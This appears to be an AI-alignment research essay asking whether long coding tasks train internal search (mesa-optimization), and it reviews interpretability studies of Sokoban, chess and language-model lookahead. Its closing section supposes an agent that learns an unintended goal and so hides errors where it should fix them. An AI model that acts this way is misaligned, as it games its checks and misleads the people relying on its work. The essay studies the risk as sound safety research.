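The second premise is that decision depth can be inferred from human completion time. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful in diverse, branching environments, however long a person would need, so they don't rely on this premise. They give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that doesn't need a mesa-optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, even for eight hours.

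They illustrate the role of diversity with a toy model. An environment has N different instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Optimization is measured in bits, and each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on a network that can contribute x bits of search of its own to each instance, and divides the rest among the N instances as learned habits. Each instance then receives

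$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. If P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², for example, the results are:

| Number of instances, N | Bits per instance from habits | Bits per instance from search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

Training does best by building habits for each instance when the number of instances, N, is small, and by building a network that searches when N is large. The formula has no term for the length of a task, so an environment consisting of a single thousand-hour job still has N = 1.

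### The objection from shallow tasks

If good local choices are enough to finish a long task, the second premise fails. Suppose two networks learn to fix 20 test failures that appear one at a time. One network reads each error message and applies the kind of repair that has usually worked. The other also simulates the next five repairs before choosing. If both pass every time, they receive the same reward, so the reward does not favour the network that searches.

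Search may even be a disadvantage. A network has a limited number of layers to process each token, and layers that simulate future repairs cannot do other work, such as recalling how a library behaves. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect that penalising the time a network takes would favour heuristics worked out during training rather than search. They also think heuristics generally have the advantage when developers use far more compute to train a model than to run it.

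Extra hours of human time add little pressure towards search if people spend them reading instructions or learning unfamiliar code. Longer tasks do reward reliability, so training on them could improve a model's memory, checking and recovery from errors without teaching it to compare sequences of actions.

The objection assumes that the model can learn good value estimates. A task's effective horizon depends on the base policy, so search may help more on the same task while the model's value estimates are still poor. The objection is therefore strongest for models that know a lot about software before they start training on long tasks. Even for those models, there are five replies to the objection.

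### Value estimates may contain search

An agent that compares only single actions may still use search to work out the value of each one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, which computes its Q-values with a built-in tree search and then takes the action with the highest one, as any locally greedy agent does. Evidence that one step of lookahead is enough, given good values, therefore doesn't show how a network obtains those values.

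The best evidence that a network can learn to do this without a built-in search comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that repeats its calculation several times before each move and was given no simulator of the game. They trained probes to read from its activations where it would move and which way it would push each box. The probes showed routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changing when they met an obstacle.

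Bush and colleagues then altered the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. Altering the last layer worked in 98.8% of attempts on the agent's own route and 80.6% of attempts on a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for alterations based on untrained probes. The plans therefore influence what the agent does.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no separate value for each competing plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing several plans.

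A later study of the same kind of network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It found that 59 of the network's channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, store planned movements. Negative values spread back from obstacles along a route and can remove it, and competing routes suppress each other until the strongest remains. Erasing the earlier contents of the 59 channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the network's other 37 channels. The researchers compare the activations to Q-values and call the network a mesa-optimizer.

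The network represents competing routes and generally selects the one that connects a box to a target first. It doesn't seem to calculate how good each complete route is, so whether this is search in the strict sense is debatable.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines the network with tree search. They turned the tree search off, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

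They looked for information about the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. At one middle layer, they replaced the activations on that move's destination square with activations from a slightly altered position. This reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect from any other square was equivalent, on average, to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe also identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

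Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the network's lookahead.

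Both games are deep, and the chess network's training examples already contained the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the program. These networks show that internal lookahead can produce good values, but not that shallow tasks would lead a network to develop lookahead. A coding agent might instead recall which data format usually works. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a different kind of network and in a small Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

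### A few deep choices may decide the reward

A task can be shallow at nearly every step and still reward search strongly. Suppose an agent makes one deep choice and 99 shallow ones, and any mistake fails the task. It gets the deep choice right half the time and each shallow one 99.8% of the time:

| Improvement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Halving the error rate on all shallow choices | 45% |
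| Always making the deep choice correctly | 82% |

Here the single deep choice offers ten times as much improvement as the 99 others.

The Sokoban agent shows that training can teach a network to spend extra computation on such choices. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on levels where placing the first box too early could block the solution, the agent pushed that box onto a target about four steps too soon. Giving the network six extra steps to compute before its first move prevented this mistake. The network had also learned to create some of this time by walking in circles before moves it could not undo. Its plans changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

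In software, though, only some steps are pivotal, and those need not be deep. The typo that made a replayed run fail is an example. Once the model has learned a rule for a deep choice, it may no longer need lookahead to make it.

Training also has to connect the final reward with the right choice. If an agent takes 100 actions and receives only a pass or a fail, the result depends on every choice, not just that one. Training could still learn from deep choices if they brought large gains, but the network might learn which option is usually best instead of how to compare options.

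### Written reasoning may do the searching

Training on deep tasks could favour external search in written reasoning over internal search. This reply is compatible with the second premise but not with the fourth, that the comparison takes place in activations.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The experiments used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model received a list of the links and the name of the node at the end of one branch, and had to name the first node on that branch. No local clue distinguished the branches, so the model had to trace the links between the end and the centre.

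The researchers trained each model on branches of one fixed length, rewarding only correct final answers and allowing no written reasoning. They counted a length as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches:

| Model and training | Most steps solved without writing |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
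| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in its prompt | 7 |

Models trained on shorter branches could sometimes solve graphs with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on graphs of that length could not learn to solve them. In a separate test, models trained on written solutions that worked back from the end could solve 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Writing out intermediate steps therefore made a large difference on a simple task.

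These results do not set a firm limit on internal lookahead. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. They also trained their own small network to do more of its written reasoning internally, which extended its range to six steps on graphs with two branches. Ordinary training includes tasks of many depths, so it may resemble the mixed training in the earlier work more than it resembles training on one fixed length.

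A step along a graph is also much simpler than a step in a software project. Seven links might correspond to seven small edits or seven major design decisions, depending on how a model represents its options. Tracing one path backwards also differs from comparing several plans, so even success on this task would not show that a network is a mesa-optimizer.

### Training environments may be deeper than tests

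Evaluation suites may contain fewer deep choices than training environments. METR's tasks are forgiving partly to avoid wasting hours of paid human work. Developers do not pay wages for the hours a model wastes in training, so they could use harsher tasks, such as the simulated company in *CEO-BENCH*.

No study appears to have measured the decision depth of the environments used to train leading coding agents. Developers have practical reasons to choose shallow environments. Reinforcement learning takes many repeated attempts, so they need tasks that a program can restart and score with little compute. Those requirements favour tasks with good tests and actions that are easy to undo. Shorter tasks also made training more stable in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

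If the training environments do turn out to be deep, the argument for internal search would rest on the depth of the tasks rather than how long they take people. A ten-minute Sokoban puzzle could create more pressure towards search than a week of repairs, so we still could not infer that pressure from human completion time.

### One search procedure may replace many habits

Hubinger and colleagues make the best case that varied tasks could favour search even if most of them are easy. A method for solving every maze can be shorter to describe than a list of every turn in one long maze. If training favours simple solutions, it may produce a general search procedure instead of many separate habits. Search can also adapt to a new task immediately, whereas a habit works only if it fits the new situation. This argument depends on the variety of tasks, so it could be right even if no single task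 rewarded search much.

The toy model assumes, however, that every instance needs a completely different policy, while software projects have much in common. Reading the error message, finding the relevant function and running the tests are useful in thousands of them. If 1,000 projects need only ten different habits, the relevant N is closer to ten than to 1,000, and in the numerical example almost all the optimization would go into habits. The same habits can therefore work on a new project even when its details are unfamiliar.

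Gradient descent must also be able to find the search procedure. It improves a network through small changes, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimization algorithm may not improve results until much of it is in place. The star graphs illustrate this problem. They were close to an ideal case for a compact general method, because models were tested on graphs they had not seen before and one simple procedure, repeated for every link, would have solved them all. Fine-tuning still failed to find that procedure at six steps, although models trained on shorter graphs could apply it at that length.

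Training on a mixture of shallow and deep tasks could let a network learn a search procedure one step at a time, so variety in depth may matter as much as variety in subject. A training set dominated by shallow tasks could still support deeper search if it contained enough problems of intermediate depth.

### What language models represent in advance

Language models learn some lookahead even from ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, writes a rhyming poem, it represents a possible rhyme for the end of a line before it starts that line, and this influences the words leading up to the rhyme. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the finding as evidence of limited planning over a single line. *What's the plan?* (2026) found similar mechanisms in other language models.

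Predicting text is a shallower task than Sokoban, but anticipating later words still helps. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that represents the word "accountant" in advance and therefore writes "an" instead of "a" before it. They found that this ability increased with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In rhyming couplets, however, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. A model can therefore develop some internal lookahead without long coding tasks, but the lookahead found so far in ordinary text is short.

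Researchers have to show that a model uses information about what may come later, not just that a probe can find it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes activations that let a probe read a later word from activations that cause the model to write that word, and a model can have the first without the second. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that reading a possible future from activations does not show that the model constructed it as an alternative to another.

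*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in a navigation task. After the model had written its reasoning, the best probe predicted its next move with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations from after the reasoning were also more informative than those from before it about sequences of up to four moves, but less informative about longer ones. The model may therefore represent a rough route before it writes its reasoning and mainly the next few moves afterward, but accurate probes alone do not show that it compares routes.

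*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports that language-model agents use more of their layers as a task continues over many turns. This could reflect planning, but a longer record of earlier actions may also take more processing to understand. There still seems to be no direct evidence of internal search in agents trained on multi-hour coding tasks.

The evidence from inside networks therefore comes mostly from tasks unlike long software work:

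| Network | Was the training task deep? | Evidence of internal lookahead | Evidence of comparing alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess network | Yes, and it learned from tree-search records | Strong | Some |
| DRC in Sokoban | Yes, with moves that cannot be undone | Strong | Competing routes, but disputed as search |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing verse | Mostly short dependencies in text | Strong within one line | Limited |
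| Networks trained on star graphs | Yes, with a controlled number of steps | Up to a few steps | Not needed for tracing a path |
| GPT-OSS-20B as an agent | Depth not measured | Probes only | Not shown |

### Search and goals are separate questions

A network that searches may have the goal its developers trained it for, or a different one. The base objective is the criterion used in training, and the mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues, who use these terms, give the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. Both goals earn the same reward until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

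The same mistake can occur without search:

| How the agent chooses | It learned to reach doors | It learned to reach red things |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Plans a route to the blue door | Plans a route to a red object |
| Habits | Walks towards anything that looks like a door | Walks towards anything red |

The Sokoban network is a mild real example of a difference between training and learned goals. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the network's plans do not include route length. The network still tends to take short routes because they usually connect first. The researchers could exploit this difference to make the network choose the longer of two routes, but they consider the difference harmless.

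A shallow coding task could also teach an unintended goal. Suppose that, during training, correct repairs always make error messages disappear. An agent might learn to remove the messages, and later hide an error instead of fixing it. Hiding it could take a single edit and no lookahead. Agents trained on long tasks could therefore have the wrong goals even if those tasks produce little internal search.

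Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Search more clearly affects what an agent with a wrong goal can do in an unfamiliar place. An agent that walks towards anything red may get stuck behind a wall, while one that searches can plan a way around it.
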